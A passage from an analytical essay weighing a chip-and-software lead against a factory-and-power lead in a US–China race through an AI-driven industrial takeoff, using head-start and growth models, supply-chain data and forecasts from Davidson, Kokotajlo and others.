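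A car factory has no EUV machine and no workers who can raise the yield of a 3-nanometre process, but none of these products needs either. China has chip factories that it could switch to AI chips, but they would not close the gap in a year. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make the processor dies for more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027 if it devoted half of its 7-nanometre capacity to them and half of the dies worked. Those chips would provide 3 million H100e, at about half an H100e each, but China would still need memory for them.

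A rival might not need many more AI chips if it could do enough damage with drones, missiles and ships. Its factories could build these during the takeoff, and it could easily get the older, simpler chips they need. China accounted for 40% of the world's production of such chips in 2025. The rival could not catch up in AI by converting its factories, but it could become harder to defeat.

### Workers, parts and materials

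Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to arrive inside AI companies while most people are still doing their usual jobs. The leader would then have an enormous supply of mental labour and almost no robots. He imagines the leader paying millions of people to work in special economic zones under an AI's direction, much like the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

He guesses that superintelligence could transform industry about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. He reasons that Elon Musk builds factories perhaps twice as fast as other top industrialists, so human managers have not reached any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is a thin basis for the number, because Musk's speed suggests that good management helps a lot but doesn't show how quickly machine tools and motors could be produced for everyone at once.

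The wartime comparison also makes the United States look stronger than it is now, because it had the world's largest manufacturing industry in 1941. Today China makes roughly three times as many cars as the United States. TIME's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* reports that China accounted for over 80% of the humanoid robots installed worldwide in 2025 and has more than half of the world's industrial robots.

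American robot makers also buy many of their parts from China. Morgan Stanley estimates that replacing all the Chinese components in the second version of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to Rhodium Group. That increase alone would not stop the leader, because on Binder's assumptions about wages and working hours, the robot would still pay for itself in about six months instead of nine weeks.

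Scarcity would be a bigger problem than price. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Rhodium Group examined. Rare-earth magnets go into chipmaking tools as well as robots, and in October 2025 China announced that it would require licences even for foreign products in which two of these rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the materials. It postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, according to the International Energy Agency. Superintelligence might shorten that or design motors that need no rare earths, but a leader that lost its supply on the first day would have to rely on stockpiles in the meantime.

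China's robot industry has the opposite weakness. *Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoid robots depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software. Each side could therefore slow down the other's robot industry, at least until the other side found substitutes.

### Building in other countries

If the United States led in AI, it could make up for its shortage of factories by using those of its trading partners. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Most of the world's workers, factories and machines are outside the United States, so American AI would be most useful if companies abroad could use it too. It might, for example, teach German workers to make better robots with the machines they already have.

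Davidson therefore expects that after human-level AI arrives, most manufacturing will take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI. This could perpetuate itself, because each generation of robots would build the next one nearby. A single American company that controlled the AI could charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of it.

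American companies could also buy the foreign factories. European investors once owned many of the mines, railways and plantations outside Europe, and the profits went back to Europe. But a factory abroad is less useful in a conflict than one at home, since the host government can seize it or stop its exports. A leader that wants industrial strength for military reasons therefore has to consider where factories are as well as who owns them.

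The American government could forbid AI companies from serving foreign customers. The companies would lose much of their revenue, and those customers might turn to Chinese AI.

### Theft and copying

The leader's advantage also depends on how long others take to copy it. Kokotajlo thinks it "quite plausible" that China could steal a leading American model's weights, the parameter values that make up the finished AI. He says security experts at the AI companies told him Chinese spies have probably already got in. The companies could keep research teams apart and let fewer people handle the weights, but they largely choose not to because it would slow them down relative to competitors.

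A rival that stole the leader's model but had only a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and could not repeat the leader's largest training runs. Theft would therefore remove the software lead but not the compute lead, which is one reason to treat chips as the more durable advantage. But a rival with many factories may not need as many copies, because a few million AI engineers might be enough to automate those factories.

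A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop during a takeoff, because once AIs do the research, no human employee has to know the most important secrets and human spies cannot get jobs in a company staffed by AIs. The leader's AIs would also be better at defending its computers. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or maybe only months, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

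This reply is stronger for software than for hardware. Davidson points out that a rival could take apart any chip, phone or robot it got hold of, and that the leader could hardly keep every copy away from it. The rival would be studying an older model, and in a fast takeoff the leader might have moved on by the time the rival finished. But a robot that can build factories would be enormously valuable to the rival even if a better one existed. Just learning that something works can also help. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, made similar systems much easier to build.

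### How long a head start has to last

A simple model shows how much time the leader needs. Suppose that two countries can both automate their industry and then double its output every *D* years. The leader starts *h* years earlier, but its rival has *m* times as many factories. Then:

*leader's output ÷ rival's output = 2<sup>h/D</sup> ÷ m*

To match a rival with *m* times as many factories, the leader needs a head start of *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*m*), where *D* is the doubling time. If the rival has twice as many factories, the head start it needs is one doubling time.

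| Head start | Ratio if output doubles every year | Ratio if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 years | 2 | 1 |
| 4 years | 8 | 2 |

Binder says that a two-year head start means four times the production when output doubles every year. The leader would then end up twice as large as a rival that began with twice the factories. If output took two years to double, the leader would only draw level. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and a lead of that length would be too short to make up for the rival's extra factories in either case.

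The relevant head start is the time until the rival can automate its own factories. A software explosion could put the leader's AI ahead by what would normally be many years of progress, but if the rival stole that AI after seven months, its factories would be only seven months behind. The model also leaves out the years needed to build the first robot factories. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

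### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson considers what happens if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. He uses this equation for a country that starts with output *Y*<sub>0</sub>:

*Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)*

The constant *k* sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. Suppose two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.05, so they initially grow at 10% and 5% a year. After five years they produce 4 and 1.3, and after eight years 10 and 1.7. A factory lead would then grow even without a further advantage in technology. This helps the country with more industry, unless AI has already raised the other country's output above that country's.

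Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow together as one economy. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output and stopped trading with other countries, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or alliance needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the United States to about 70%. He thinks China could also pass half, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out.

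No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For instance, the United States would have to recreate ASML's expertise before it could expand its fabs. Davidson replies that a country growing at unprecedented speed might accept a temporary loss, or reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so.

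He worries more that others will copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the leader in AI probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Governments might have to block sales that would make their own citizens richer, which would be hard to sustain in a democracy with competing companies. He thinks an alliance led by the United States could do this against authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power might also be able to do it.

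A single company would have an even harder time. Davidson supposes that it has $1 trillion of factories and machines and nine months before competitors catch up, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its stock would have to double about every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, overtaking would take almost nine years. Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling but later called it more plausible if a software explosion came first.

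### The same two countries over one year and ten

The two cases below begin with one country ahead in chips and software and another ahead in factories and power. The numbers are loosely based on the United States and China at the end of 2026. The chip leader has 40 million H100e and receives another 40 million in the first year, while the factory leader has 4 million, makes 2 million, and gets none from abroad. The factory leader has twice the manufacturing output, but its AI is seven months behind.

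In the one-year case, AI goes from human-level research ability to far beyond it by December. This case assumes that by then, AI-directed work has raised the chip leader's manufacturing output by 20%, while the factory leader's output has grown by 5%.

In the ten-year case, the chip leader's yearly output of AI computing power grows 1.7-fold a year, the pace Dean expected once wafers ran short. The factory leader's output grows 2.1-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei up to 2030. Neither side retires any chips. The chip leader needs three years to build its first automated industry, and the factory leader follows seven months later. After that, both double their manufacturing output every two years.

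| | Start | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip leader's AI chips | 40 million H100e | 80 million | 11.5 billion |
| Factory leader's AI chips | 4 million H100e | 6 million | 3 billion |
| Chip leader's manufacturing output | 1 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Factory leader's manufacturing output | 2 | 2.1 | 18 |

After one year, the chip leader has 13 times as many chips as the factory leader. If its software is also ten times as efficient, it can run about 130 times as many copies of an equally good AI. The factory leader still has most of the factories and more spare power, but it cannot use either to run AI without chips.

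If the factory leader stole the best model in December, the chip leader's advantage in copies would fall back to 13 to 1. At 1.6 AI workers per H100e, the low end of the earlier estimate for GPT-5, the factory leader could still run almost 10 million of them, and it would have twice as many factories for them to improve. The chip leader wins outright only if it can disarm or coerce its rival with AI alone, or keep its secrets long enough to build an industry of its own. Otherwise the contest continues after the takeoff, and factories become more important.

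After ten years, the chip leader still has almost four times as many chips as the factory leader, but the factory leader makes 1.6 times as many goods. The factory leader also has more than enough chips for its robots. Even a billion robots, at a quarter of an H100e each, would use less than a tenth of its chips.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the factory leader's chip production grew 2.5-fold a year, it would end the decade slightly ahead in chips too. If that production grew only 1.7-fold a year, the chip leader would be ahead by 20 to 1. And if the chip leader could keep its rival from automating industry for four years instead of seven months, it would end with twice the rival's manufacturing output.

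Electricity supply might also help the factory leader. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. With Huawei's less efficient chips, the same electricity would provide as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. That would still be enough to match American computing power, if China could make the chips.

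### Which advantage decides a race

The AI Futures Project expects the critical period in 2027 and 2028, when China would still be short of chips. The group agrees that if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, with more chips of its own and an advantage in energy. The start date also matters in the model above. If a takeoff began eight years later, the chip leader would be ahead by about 6 to 1 at the start, or 2 to 1 if the factory leader's chip production grew 2.5-fold a year. Even a very fast takeoff would then favour the chip leader less than it would today.

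The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in a 2024 book, as the Internet Governance Project summarises it, that national power depends more on putting new technologies to work across an economy than on being the first to develop them. His evidence comes from past industrial revolutions, which took decades. It is good evidence about a slow takeoff, but AI that improved itself within a year would leave little time for it to spread through the economy in the way he describes.

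China seems to be preparing for a slower takeoff. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* presents a working paper by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen on China's strategy of building AI into production as quickly as possible. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball finds that each country has chosen the strategy that suits it, with the United States concentrating on advanced AI software and China on robots and other machines.

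So a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win in industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility for authoritarian states in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast. In a November 2026 episode, Forethought considered whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and far more solar energy is available in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But factories in space would probably come too late to help in the first years of an industrial explosion.

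Allies could help much sooner. Rhodium Group argues that the United States cannot match China's industrial scale alone but could together with countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. In the head-start model, such an alliance would reduce *m*, the rival's advantage in factories. If the alliance had as many factories as China, even a lead of a few months would put it ahead, as long as its members shared both the AI and the factories. But they would have to trust one another with technology that could make any one of them dominant, and some might prefer cheap Chinese robots to an American monopoly.
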